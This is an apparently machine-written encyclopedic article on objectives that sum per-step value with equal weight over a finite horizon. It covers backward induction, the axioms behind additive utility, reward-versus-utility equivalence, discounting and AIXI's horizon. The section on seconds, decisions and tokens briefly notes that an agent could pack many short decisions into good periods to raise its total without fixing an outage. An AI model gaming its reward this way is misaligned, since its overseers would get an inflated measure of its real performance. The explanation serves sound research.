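# Objectives that add up value over a finite number of timesteps with equal weight

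## How value is added up over a fixed window

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its designer gives it an objective, which is a rule that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. For one common kind of objective, the designer divides time into steps, chooses how to measure value at each step and how many steps count, and adds up the measures with equal weight. Planning research, operations research and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards) all use versions of this rule. It is straightforward for a robot that carries mail around an office, but when an agent works for years on behalf of a person whose wishes change, the choice of what to measure and the decision to weight all steps equally affect the agent's behaviour in ways that are hard to see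 from the formula.

### The parts of the objective

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey of methods for acting under uncertainty, use the example of an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. A timestep (or time-slice) is one unit of time. At each timestep the world is in some state. For the robot, the state includes where it is, whether mail is waiting and whether the user wants coffee. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state because of both the action and events outside the agent's control, such as the arrival of more mail. The sequence of states and actions is called a history. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it may meet, including situations that never come up. An example is "Pick up mail if there is any, otherwise stay put."

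The horizon, T, is the number of timesteps that count, and those T steps make up the window. The objective is then to maximise

E[u(1) + u(2) + … + u(T)]

Here u(t) is the per-timestep measure, the number that timestep t contributes. Equal weighting means that every u(t) in the sum has the same coefficient, 1. The sum leaves out everything after step T. E stands for expected value. An agent can seldom know which history its policy will produce, only how likely each history is, so the calculation multiplies each history's total by its probability and adds the products. A policy with an even chance of a total of 10 or 30 has an expected value of 20, the same as a policy that yields 20 for certain.

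In one example from Boutilier and colleagues, a robot gains 10 at each timestep when no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and loses 1 for every action except staying put. Over six timesteps, the robot waits in an empty mailroom (10), picks up mail that has just arrived (−1), moves twice (−1 and −1), hands the mail to the user (−1) and ends with no mail left to collect or deliver (10), for a total of 16.

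The agent maximises the whole sum, so it may accept several low values to get a higher one later. Hutter (2003) illustrates this with chess in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical theory of general-purpose agents that starts from the same objective. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a won game, an agent that maximised just the next reward would have nothing to guide it for most of the game. It would still play very badly with finer-grained rewards, such as a count of the pieces on the board.

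### Sums, averages and finite totals

Dividing the total by T gives the average value per timestep. As long as T is fixed, the sum and the average rank all policies identically, because dividing every expected total by the same positive number doesn't change their order. It also makes no difference whether the division comes before or after taking the expectation. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, treats the sum and the average as equivalent for an agent with a known lifespan. The two can rank policies differently if the agent's actions change the number of steps.

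A fixed window also keeps the total finite. If each timestep contributes between 0 and 10, the total over T steps lies between 0 and 10T, so any two policies can be compared by their totals. Without a last step, a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have totals that grow without bound, so the totals no longer show which is better. If rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running total never converges. In his 2003 work, Hutter says he restricts the agent to a finite lifetime mainly because the limit might not exist.

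The usual way to handle an endless horizon is discounting, which gives value less weight with each step of delay. A finite window does not need it. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) note in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the return over a fixed number of steps is bounded, so the discount factor can be 1 (no discounting). Shao (2025) makes the same observation in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*. However, somebody has to choose the window's length, T. Hutter remarks that the lifetime is often unknown in advance, for instance because people decide how long to run a system after seeing how well it performs.

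### Scoring the end, or the whole history

Adding up value across timesteps is a substantive choice, and other assumptions lead to other objectives. Boutilier and colleagues start with a value function that can assign numbers to entire histories in any way. They get a sum only by assuming that value accrues at each stage and that the stage values are added together.

A designer might score only the final state. Classical AI planning works roughly this way, because any plan that reaches the goal beats any plan that does not, whatever happens along the way. Or the designer might score the whole history by some feature of the sequence that no single step has. Shao studies such goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing properties of sequences. It can express, for example, the requirement that an agent reach one place and never enter another. The agent then maximises the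 probability that its whole run satisfies the requirement.

To see the difference, suppose the laboratory's user marks its tidiness from 0 to 10 at each of four timesteps, and three policies are certain to produce the marks below. The whole-history score here is the lowest mark in the sequence, a reasonable rule for a room that must never become unusable.

| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum (average) | Final state only | Whole history: worst mark |
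|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean at once, then neglect | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | **26** (6.5) | 3 | 3 |
| Neglect, then clean at the end | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 18 (4.5) | **10** | 1 |
| Keep it passable throughout | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 (5) | 5 | **5** |

Under the sum, cleaning at once is the best policy, because three good marks outweigh one bad one. If only the last mark counts, the best policy is to neglect the room until the end. Under the worst-mark rule, it is the policy that never does well and never does badly. The sum also doesn't depend on the order of the marks. Both 3, 6, 8, 9 and 9, 8, 6, 3 add up to 26, though the laboratory is getting cleaner in the first case and messier in the second.

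How sharp these boundaries are depends partly on what the designer puts into the state. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not let mail sit undelivered for more than ten minutes. No sum over states can express this rule if the state records only whether mail is waiting, but a sum can express it if the state also records how long the mail has waited. Recording the waiting time creates many more states and makes the description of what each action does clumsier. The worst-mark rule can be handled the same way. The state records the lowest mark so far, and u(t) is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the recorded mark.

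### Working backwards from the last step

Trying every policy is impractical even for small problems. With ten states, two actions and four timesteps, there are 2 to the power of 40 ways to assign an action to each state at each step, or about a trillion. Backward induction avoids this search by first choosing the best action at the last timestep for every state the agent might be in. It then uses the values of those states to choose the best actions at the second-to-last timestep, and repeats this back to the start.

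A small problem from Pardo and colleagues illustrates the method. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it receives a reward of -1 for each step it spends there. The window is two steps long.

At the last step, an agent in A should jump, because it earns 1 and the penalties that would follow fall outside the window. A is therefore worth 1 with one step left. An agent in B can only receive the penalty, so B is worth −1. At the first step, staying earns 0 and leads to A, for a total of 0 + 1 = 1. Jumping earns 1 and leads to B, for a total of 1 − 1 = 0, so the best policy is to stay at the first step and jump at the last.

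The best action in state A at the first step is the opposite of the best action there at the second, only because less of the window remains. An agent that cannot tell how many steps are left cannot follow this policy, and Pardo and colleagues say that the best it can do is always stay put. That is slightly too strong for a two-step window, where an agent that tosses a coin each time it is in A averages a quarter of a point. With three or more steps, even randomising gains nothing.

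In general form, write W(t, s) for the highest expected total that the agent can still collect from step t onwards if it is in state s. Then

W(t, s) = max over actions of E[u(t) + W(t+1, s′)], with W(T+1, s) = 0 for every s

where s′ is the state that follows. The zero at the end is where the calculation starts, and it encodes the rule that nothing after step T counts. The method loses nothing by working in this order: according to *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), a paper comparing two theories of rational action, every policy that is optimal from each state at each step satisfies this kind of recursion. That the best rule for choosing actions generally changes from step to step is likewise a standard result for finite horizons, one that *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates for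 sequential decision problems.

The number of remaining steps also matters when actions can fail, because extra steps allow the agent to try again. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an office robot has a letter to deliver and a coffee order to fill, and it must fetch each item before delivering it. The robot earns 1 for each timestep with no mail waiting and 3 for each timestep with no coffee order outstanding, and this version of the problem has no penalty for moving. Mail delivery always succeeds, but coffee delivery has only a 30% chance of success.

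With two actions left, the robot should fetch the mail, which is certain to yield 1, while fetching the coffee has an expected value of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. With three actions left, it should fetch the coffee because it has time for two delivery attempts. If the first attempt succeeds, the reward of 3 counts at two timesteps, for a total of 6. If it fails, the second attempt still has an expected value of 0.9. The expected total for coffee is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.43, compared with 2 for the mail.

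Agents can learn such policies by trial and error if they receive the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on a task in which a car stuck behind a slow queue earns a reward only if it reaches an exit in time. Waiting advances the car one slot with probability 50%. Overtaking advances it with probability 80% but has a 10% risk of a crash that ends the attempt. Agents that received the remaining time adjusted their risk-taking to it. Those without it could learn only a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

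Backward induction shows how the best action can depend on the number of steps left. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better than waiting because it succeeds 80% of the time rather than 50%. With two steps left, it is better to wait first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. Overtaking at once gives 88%, if the remaining 10% of attempts leave the car where it was.

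Counting nothing after step T also affects what agents learn to do. In the same study, a simulated hopping robot learned to throw itself forward as its time ran out, which gained a little distance but ended in a fall that would have ruined any longer run. With an endless discounted horizon, infinitely many steps always remain, so there is always a best policy that ignores the step number.

### What happens at a step, and how the world looks from it

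None of this settles what u(t) measures, and there are two quite different ways to fill it in.

An event-based measure scores each timestep only on what happens at that step. For example, a shopkeeper who adds up daily takings counts a Tuesday sale only in Tuesday's figure, and the week's total is the sum of the daily figures. The mail robot, the marked laboratory and the trap all use such measures, if "what happens" includes the state of things at the time.

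An evaluator-based measure scores the world at each timestep as judged by the person who exists at that step. For example, a woman might mark her whole life once a year, including what she has done, how things stand, and what she expects to come. A tattoo she got at twenty counts toward her marks at twenty, thirty, and sixty, each time according to her tastes at that age. The value at step t is u(t) = v(t, h), where h is the entire history of the world and v(t, h) is its value to the person at step t. The averageCorrigibility metric, a proposed score for how well an AI agent keeps the person it serves in control, follows this pattern.

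The two kinds of measure can score the same act differently even when people agree on the facts. In a four-year window, the tattoo might delight her in the first year, adding 4 to that year's mark, and then embarrass her, lowering the mark by 2 in each of the next three years. The tattoo would then lower the evaluator-based total by 2. An event-based count that scored each year's new events by that year's tastes would record only the +4 from the first year.

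An event-based measure gives no weight to anything that happens after step T. An evaluator-based measure gives no weight to judgements made after step T, but later events can still affect the sum because the person at step T may care a great deal about them. Backward induction is also harder under an evaluator-based measure. The agent at step t must keep track of what earlier versions of the person valued, since their judgements depend on events that have yet to happen.

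## What adding and equal weighting assume

Whatever u(t) measures, an agent that adds it up with equal weights ranks histories in a way that a reasonable person might not. This ranking requires three assumptions. Separability means that the ranking of what happens at some steps doesn't depend on what happens at the others. Permutation invariance means that swapping the contents of two steps leaves a history exactly as good as before. Additive independence means that the ranking of gambles depends only on the probabilities of outcomes at each step, and not on how outcomes at different steps depend on each other.

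### From separability to a sum

Separability requires that if two histories have the same content at step 3 and one history is better, it stays better when that content changes to the same new content in both. The worst-mark rule for the laboratory violates this. If the third mark is 10, marks of 7 and 7 beat marks of 5 and 9, because the lowest marks are 7 and 5. If the third mark is 3, the two histories tie, because 3 is the lowest mark in both.

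Everyday tastes also violate this assumption. Someone who likes variety prefers fish after a meal of meat, and meat after a meal of fish. Economists call such links between meals complementarities, and Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, remark that a theory of consumption over time should account for them.

If a ranking is separable, a sum can usually represent it. The standard theorem goes back to 1960 and Gerard Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves a slightly more general version. Suppose that what happens at a step can vary without gaps, as a temperature can, and that at least three steps are essential, meaning that each makes a difference to the ranking in at least one case. Write x(t) for what happens at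 step t. Then a sum of continuous functions

v₁(x(1)) + v₂(x(2)) + … + v_T(x(T))

represents the ranking exactly when the ranking is separable, continuous and a weak order. A weak order compares every pair of histories and is transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes to a history never make its place in the ranking jump.

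With only two essential steps, separability is too weak. Suppose a designer wants to reward evenness and scores two laboratory marks by their total plus the lower of the two. A higher mark at either step is better whatever the other mark is, so the ranking is separable. Marks of 8 and 2 tie with 4 and 4, since both score 12. Marks of 4 and 0 tie with 1 and 2, since both score 4. If a sum v₁ + v₂ represented the ranking, these two ties would give

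v₁(8) + v₂(2) = v₁(4) + v₂(4)
v₁(4) + v₂(0) = v₁(1) + v₂(2)

Adding the equations and cancelling leaves v₁(8) + v₂(0) = v₁(1) + v₂(4). But 8 followed by 0 scores 8, while 1 followed by 4 scores 6, so no sum can reproduce the designer's ranking. For two steps, Wakker's theorem therefore also requires the Thomsen condition, under which the third tie must hold whenever the first two do.

The background conditions matter more than they seem to. Whole-number marks have gaps, and Wakker notes that for finite sets of outcomes the exact conditions form an infinite list of axioms, with no straightforward way to test them. Continuity can also have empirical consequences when combined with the other conditions. He gives an example of observations that are consistent with each condition singly but not with all of them together. Debreu's theorem also assumes that any content at one step can go with any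 content at another. An agent's histories don't satisfy this assumption, because a robot cannot deliver a letter it never picked up. Mongin and Pivato obtain an additive form without it, for many restricted sets of possible histories.

For streams with no last step, the best-known conditions come from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate and repair them. Only the first two periods need to be separable from the rest. Stationarity extends this to later periods. It requires that a preference between two streams with the same first period stay the same when that period is removed and everything else moves one period earlier. Together with continuity, a first period that matters, and some restriction on the remote future, these conditions yield a sum with a constant discount factor strictly between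 0 and 1, which rules out equal weights. Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) had already derived impatience, for broad classes of streams, from simple postulates about an endless future. In a finite window the theorems allow equal weights, but separability alone doesn't imply them, since each v can be a different function.

Becker and Boyd, in a survey of dynamic models in economics, attribute the dominance of additive utility to its mathematical simplicity and say that economists pushed aside the question of whether it is plausible.

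### Exchanging two steps

In the additive form, permutation invariance makes the weights equal. It means that swapping the contents of any two steps, with the other steps held fixed, leaves the sequence equally good. For contents a and b at steps 1 and 2, this gives v₁(a) + v₂(b) = v₁(b) + v₂(a), and so v₁(a) − v₂(a) = v₁(b) − v₂(b). The two functions therefore differ only by a constant. Since a constant doesn't affect the ranking, one function u can serve for both steps, and by the same reasoning for all of them. A discount factor below 1 violates permutation invariance, because moving the better of two outcomes to the later step lowers the total.

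The philosophical case for the premise is temporal neutrality, the view that a good's date is no reason to count it for more or less. A toothache on Thursday will hurt as much as the same toothache today. Later goods are often less certain, but then the uncertainty justifies giving them less weight, not the date. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that "a smaller present good is not to be preferred to a greater future good", which David Velleman quotes in *Well-Being and Time*. Frank Ramsey, in his 1928 theory of how much a nation should save, added up enjoyment over time without discounting. He called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed it on a weak imagination.

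Velleman doubts that well-being adds up at all. He describes two lives with the same total of momentary well-being. One begins in deprivation and climbs through setbacks to success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and declines into a miserable old age. He thinks most people would judge the first life better. His argument requires only that this judgement is reasonable to entertain, even if it is wrong, because an additive theory rules it out in advance.

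Velleman argues that people who prefer the climb, if asked why, would say that a life that gets better is, other things being equal, better than one that gets worse. He thinks they would be unlikely to say that the joys and miseries of adulthood are more intense than those of childhood, which would suggest they hadn't accepted that the totals are equal. He also points out that, on the additive view, fifteen good years would raise the lowest value to which the life could fall. This is true of the laboratory, where marks run from 0 to 10 and a first mark of 9 guarantees a total of at least 9. But he says nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography as setting such limits on how the life might turn out.

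The philosopher Michael Slote had earlier used a similar pair of cases against neutrality. One politician reaches high office late, after years out of power, and dies in office. Another holds the same office when young, does as much good, then loses power permanently. Slote thinks the first was more fortunate, and concludes that what happens late in life naturally carries more weight. On a mild reading, a year in office brings more well-being to an older person, so the measure should give that year a higher number and the sum can stay as it is. On a stronger reading, two equal amounts of well-being contribute unequally to the life because they come at different times, which contradicts Sidgwick. A designer who accepted this reading could still add up value, but with heavier weights on later steps.

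Velleman shares Slote's judgement about the politicians but rejects his explanation. He suggests that a politician who knew nothing else about his career would probably not care whether his ten successful years fell in his thirties or his fifties. He would care whether the success came after a long rise or before a decline. Velleman also compares two lives that are equally good day by day. In one, ten troubled years of marriage end in divorce and a happy second marriage. In the other, the first marriage survives the same ten years and becomes happy. The troubled years are wasted in the first life, but in the second the later happiness builds on them. Since the two lives have the same value at every timestep, no choice of weights can rank one above the other. If Velleman is right that they differ in value, the problem is adding up the timesteps, not how they are weighted.

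A different chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, defends the additive view. It treats no period of life as inherently less valuable for the person than any other, and lets narrative count only where it affects experience. A defender could then answer the marriage example by denying that the days are equally good. If people take satisfaction in having come through the difficult years, that satisfaction belongs in the daily marks, and if they feel none, it is harder to see what they have gained. This disagreement is unresolved, but it matters much less for an office robot than for a human life, since few people care whether a laboratory's tidy weeks come before or after its untidy ones.

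### Two coin tosses

Separability and permutation invariance determine only the ranking of histories that are certain to happen. Squaring a non-negative total or taking its square root preserves that ranking but can change which of two gambles has the higher expected value.

In a two-step example, each step is worth 1 or 0. A matched toss gives (1, 1) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. A mixed toss gives (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. Both tosses offer an even chance of a 1 at each step, and they differ only in whether the two steps have the same value. An agent that maximises the expected total is indifferent, because the matched toss has an expected total of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 and the mixed toss always gives 1. An agent that maximises the expected square root of the total prefers the mixed toss (1 versus about 0.71). An agent that maximises the expected square of the total prefers the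 matched toss (2 versus 1).

Indifference in all such cases is additive independence. Fishburn (1969), in *A Study of Independence in Multivariate Utility Theory*, investigated independence conditions for preferences over gambles of this sort, whose outcomes have several components. If U is the utility of a whole history, indifference between the two tosses means that

U(1, 1) + U(0, 0) = U(1, 0) + U(0, 1)

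If the same equation holds with any contents a and b in place of the two 1s, rearranging it gives U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b) − U(0, 0), a sum of one term for each step. So for an agent that already maximises expected utility, additive independence implies separability. Additive independence is the most demanding of the three premises.

A plain count of good steps treats the mixed and matched tosses as equal, but it is easy to find cases where this seems wrong. Suppose that 1 means a food delivery arrives, and that a household can go one day without food but not two. The mixed toss is clearly better, because it rules out two empty days. Now suppose that 1 means the power stays on during one half of an operation, and that the patient recovers only if it stays on throughout. The matched toss is clearly better, because the mixed toss is certain to fail.

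### Letting the measure see the past

The natural reply is that the designer has chosen the wrong measure, since the formula allows u(2) to depend on what happened at step 1. For the household, a delivery at step 2 might count only if none arrived at step 1. The matched toss then has an expected total of 0.5 and the mixed toss a total of 1, as they should.

The same device can distinguish rising sequences from falling ones. Suppose the first step contributes its mark, and each later step contributes its mark plus half the change from the previous mark. Marks of 3, 6, 8 and 9 then total 29, and the same marks in reverse total 23, whereas the plain sum is 26 for both. The changes add up to the last mark minus the first, so the new total equals the plain sum plus half that difference. Weighting the new step values equally is therefore equivalent to weighting the original marks unequally, with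 0.5 on the first, 1.5 on the last and 1 on the rest.

Taken far enough, this reply empties the sum of content. Let U be any utility over histories, including unfinished ones, and let each timestep contribute the amount by which it changes U:

u(t) = U(history up to step t) − U(history up to step t − 1)

Adding these changes over the window gives the utility of the finished history minus a constant, the utility of the empty history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses this construction to show that any preferences obeying the standard axioms of expected utility can trivially be written as a sum of rewards if the reward may depend on the entire history. This includes the preferences of an agent that wants its last action to match its first, or of one that cares about making up for a bad decade.

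Stuart Armstrong reaches the same result in a different way in *Utility versus Reward function*. He compares reward functions, which assign a number to each sequence of past actions and observations, with utility functions, which assign numbers to states of the world. If the agent knows how many steps it will take, either kind of function can be converted into the other, and maximising either leads to the same choices. Adding up the rewards along the history gives a utility. To turn a utility into rewards, one fixes any reference policy and, at each step, gives the agent a reward equal to the change in the utility it could expect by following that policy from then on.

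The equivalence between utilities and rewards depends on the finite window. Armstrong considers an endless case in which the agent has two actions and gets a utility of 1 only if it never takes the second. If the reference policy is sure to take the second action eventually, its expected utility is zero at every point, so every reward is zero and the agent has no reason to avoid the second action. The equivalence also assumes that the agent calculates every expectation perfectly. He suggests that for real systems, utilities are more useful when the designer knows which final outcomes are ideal, and rewards are more useful when the designer knows which next moves are good.

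Over a finite window, therefore, any expected-utility maximiser can be described as maximising an equal-weight sum, unless there is a limit on what information the measure can depend on. An event-based measure has such a limit, but an evaluator-based measure doesn't, so the additive form doesn't restrict it. It is restricted instead by the requirement that v(t, h) be the actual judgement of the person at step t, so a designer who adjusts that number to get a better ranking is no longer measuring the person's judgement.

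### Which goals fit a limited measure

Reinforcement learning usually requires a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience. Some simple goals then have no additive form. Suppose an agent turns left or right twice and succeeds if both turns are the same. If u(1) and u(2) depend only on the current turn, the two successful histories together use each of the four possible numbers once, and so do the two failures. The successes therefore have the same combined total as the failures, so the successes can't both score higher than both failures. Recording the first turn in the agent's state removes the problem, as with the undelivered mail. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward expresses the task. It also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists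 and construct one if it does.

Bowling and colleagues identify the exact condition that preferences over histories must meet, in addition to the standard axioms. They call it temporal γ-indifference. In the undiscounted case, γ = 1, it comes down to another coin toss. Suppose the agent will get one of two futures with equal probability, perhaps a delightful one and a dreary one, and that an extra step, such as an hour's wait, must come before one of them. The agent must not care which future the wait delays. Writing h and k for the futures and w for the wait, indifference gives

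U(w, h) + U(k) = U(w, k) + U(h)

and hence U(w, h) − U(h) = U(w, k) − U(k). The wait adds the same amount whatever follows it. If every possible step behaves this way, each has a fixed value of its own, and the value of a history is the plain total. Given the standard axioms, this one condition yields separability, equal weights and indifference between the matched and mixed tosses. In the general case the later part of the history counts γ times as much after the extra step as before it, and γ may depend on what happened at that step.

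The standard axioms also rule out some goals. One of them, completeness, requires every pair of options to be ranked, with ties allowed. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may be incomparable, meaning that neither ranks above the other and they aren't equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values (those with no common scale).

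In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) derives an objective from seven axioms for rational planning over an infinite horizon, including one that requires plans to stay consistent from one step to the next. The objective is a sum in which the weight on the future may vary with the state and the action. This weight may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the cumulative weight on the distant future shrinks toward zero. Equally weighted sums for tasks that end satisfy all seven axioms, but the axioms don't imply equal weights or any other constant discount rate.

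Pitis illustrates this with a walker who follows a cliff forever along one of three paths. Staying on the low path has a value of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the walker can jump down a level but never climb back. These values, together with some for routes that include jumps, seem sensible. But when Pitis fits rewards with a constant discount factor of 0.9 to the best plans, staying on the high path gets a value of −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses their order. A constant discount factor can always reproduce the best policy and its value, but it may misrank inferior policies, which matters for any agent too limited to find the best one.

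Pitis also cites a review of human behaviour by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), which found little empirical support for discounted sums. He doesn't take this as a refutation, because people often choose irrationally. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that a sum of simple per-step scores will match what a particular person wants.

### Seconds, decisions and tokens

Equal weighting also requires a decision about what counts as one step. Suppose an AI agent built on a language model has an hour to bring a broken website back and write up the incident. Each step counts as 1 if the site is up and 0 if it is down. A step could be a second, a decision, or a token, which is one of the short pieces of text the model produces in sequence.

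Under the first plan, the agent patches the fault at once and brings the site back after 10 minutes of rapid decisions. It then spends most of the remaining time writing and waiting for tests. Under the second plan, the agent waits 40 minutes for a backup to load and then makes many small checks on the running site. Each plan takes 3,600 seconds, 20 decisions and 10,000 tokens, so the window is the same length for both plans whichever of these units the designer uses as the timestep.

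| Plan | Seconds with the site up | Decisions with the site up | Tokens with the site up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at once | **3,000** | 6 | **6,000** |
| Restore from backup | 1,200 | **16** | 5,000 |

Patching wins by a wide margin if every second gets equal weight, wins narrowly if every token does, and loses badly if every decision does, even though the plans and the quality of the site at every moment are the same in all three cases. Weighting decisions equally gives extra weight to the minutes when the agent is busy. A visitor to the site would presumably want seconds weighted equally, but an engineer who defines a step as one pass through the agent's program has chosen to weight decisions equally, perhaps without noticing.

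With equal weights, dividing every step into ten equal parts multiplies every total by ten, so their ranking stays the same. An uneven division can change the ranking, because it gives more weight to stretches of time with more steps. A constant discount factor has to be adjusted even when the division is even. Pitis compares it to an interest rate, which is larger per year than per month.

The problem also depends on what the measure counts. If it counts events, such as letters delivered, each letter is counted once no matter how many timesteps the designer divides the day into, provided the window covers the same period. If it records a level, such as whether a site is up or how satisfied a person is, the level is added again at every timestep for as long as it lasts. Evaluator-based measures work this second way, so a person whose judgement is added daily has 365 times as many entries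 in a year as one whose judgement is added annually.

When the steps are decisions or tokens, the agent has some control over how many fall in each stretch of time. It could make one long decision during a site outage and many short ones once the site was running again. That would raise its total without shortening the outage.

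## Equal weights compared with discounting

Once the designer has settled what counts as a step, each step still needs a weight. The general form of the objective is

E[w(1)u(1) + w(2)u(2) + w(3)u(3) + …]

where w(t) is the weight on timestep t. If w(t) is 1 up to step T and 0 afterwards, this is the equal-weight sum. If w(t) = γ^(t−1) for some γ below 1, it is exponential discounting. With γ = 0.95 the weights run 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on, shrinking forever without reaching zero. The long-run average comes from giving each of the first T steps a weight of 1/T and then letting T grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists all three among the standard objectives, along with tasks that end when the agent reaches a particular state.

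### A cost now and a gain at every later step

Suppose the office robot can reorganise the mailroom. Doing so lowers value by 50 at that step and raises it by 1 at every later step. With equal weights, the net gain is the number of later steps in the window minus 50, so reorganising is worthwhile whenever more than 50 steps remain. In a window of 200 steps, this holds through step 149.

Under discounting, the length of the future matters much less. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the value of receiving R at every step forever, starting now, as R/(1 − γ), which is 20 for R = 1 and γ = 0.95. The robot's gains start one step later, so even if the office stays open forever they are worth only 0.95 × 20 = 19, which is too little to make reorganising worthwhile.

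A more patient robot could decide to reorganise, but only if its γ is above about 0.98, because the discounted gains total at most γ/(1 − γ) and must exceed the loss of 50. With γ = 0.99, an endless stream of gains is worth 99, and reorganising is worthwhile if at least 70 more steps follow. Under the long-run average, reorganising is worthwhile for any finite loss, because a single loss averaged over endlessly many steps is zero. But a robot maximising that average also has no reason to reorganise now rather than a thousand steps later.

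### Sticking to a plan

An agent is time-consistent if, without new information, it still wants to carry out its earlier plan later on. An agent that weights timesteps equally is time-consistent if its window is fixed on the calendar, for example from 1 January to 31 December. If in March it found a better way to spend the rest of the year than its January plan for the same situation, it could have included that improvement in January and expected a higher total, so the January plan wasn't the best one. Hutter states that, for an agent with a fixed lifetime in a known environment, the policy with the highest total from the start also has the highest remaining total at every later point, among policies with the same history up to then.

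This argument also works with unequal weights. Every day in June could count double, provided June still counts double when it arrives. But the agent must keep maximising the whole sum. If the measure is event-based, the agent can drop the terms for January and February in March, because nothing it does can change them. An evaluator-based measure requires it to keep the January person's judgement, because events in June can still affect that judgement. Dropping it could lead the agent to abandon its plan.

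Discounting usually depends on the delay rather than the date. In January, an agent with a monthly discount factor of γ gives March a weight of γ². When March comes, the agent gives March a weight of 1 and April a weight of γ. All the weights from March onwards have grown by the same factor, so the agent ranks the remaining plans as before.

Among rules in which a reward's weight depends only on its delay, exponential discounting with a constant γ is the only one that prevents preference reversals over an endless future. It reduces the weight by the same proportion for every extra step of delay. Suppose instead that the weights for delays of zero, one and two steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At step 1, the agent prefers a reward of 16 at step 3 (worth 5.3) to a reward of 10 at step 2 (worth 5). At step 2, the 10 is worth 10 and the 16 is worth only 8, so the agent now prefers the 10. An equally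 weighted window that moves forward with the agent also allows reversals, because the weight drops from 1 to 0 at the window's far edge.

### Choosing a horizon for AIXI

Hutter had to choose among these options for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter describes the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model, and he wanted one that would suit any problem.

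A fixed lifetime gives the right answer only when people know it in advance. If they may switch the agent off early, it shouldn't delay good results for a marginal gain. Discounting handles this when the agent has the same probability γ of surviving each cycle, because γ^t is then the probability that it is still running after t cycles. Hutter objects that γ introduces its own arbitrary time scale, 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 cycles for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Moving γ towards 1 brings back the problems of an infinite horizon.

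Hutter also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age. If the weight on cycle k is 1/k², an agent at cycle 100 gives half as much weight to cycle 141 as to the present one, and an agent at cycle 1,000 gives half as much to cycle 1,414. He compares this to people, who at age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. He thinks such a rule might meet every practical need but dislikes building in a limit on foresight from the start.

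A simpler version looks ahead a fixed multiple of the agent's age and ignores everything beyond that. Hutter treats it as qualitatively similar to weighting timestep k by 1/k², but the two differ in time consistency. The 1/k² weight on a given timestep never changes, while the end of the simpler version's window moves later as the agent ages.

The version he favours gives cycle k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number k. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. A designer who wants a less patient agent can scale down the later rewards. No program can compute K exactly, but AIXI is uncomputable anyway.

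The remaining option is to let the lifetime go to infinity and choose an action that is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. At least one such action always exists if the set of actions is finite. In an example from Hutter, an agent must work √l days in a row to earn l days of holiday, and it receives a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. An agent with 110 days to live works for 10 and takes 100 off, for a total reward of 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only about 73. The best initial stretch of work grows with the lifetime, so an agent with no last day keeps working, never takes a holiday, and gets a total reward of zero, the worst possible result.

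Averaging doesn't solve the problem. An agent can behave in any way for its first k cycles and then switch to the best policy, and in simple environments its long-run average will be the same as if it had followed the best policy from the start. Comparing policies by their accumulated advantage over the average would distinguish them, but in general environments this quantity may not converge. Hutter is undecided about how much the horizon matters. It may hardly matter once it is large enough, for which he suggests 2^(2^16) cycles, or it may be a central problem for any system that plans.

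### Training with a discount when the goal has none

Designers of learning agents had a more practical reason to discount. The total reward of a long run varies a great deal by chance, which makes it hard to learn from. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) observed in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* that researchers nearly always trained neural-network agents with a discount, even when they wanted the highest undiscounted total. When Li and colleagues ran the same policy repeatedly from the same starting point, the variance of the undiscounted total rose sharply with the length of the run, while the variance of the total discounted at γ = 0.99 stayed fairly low.

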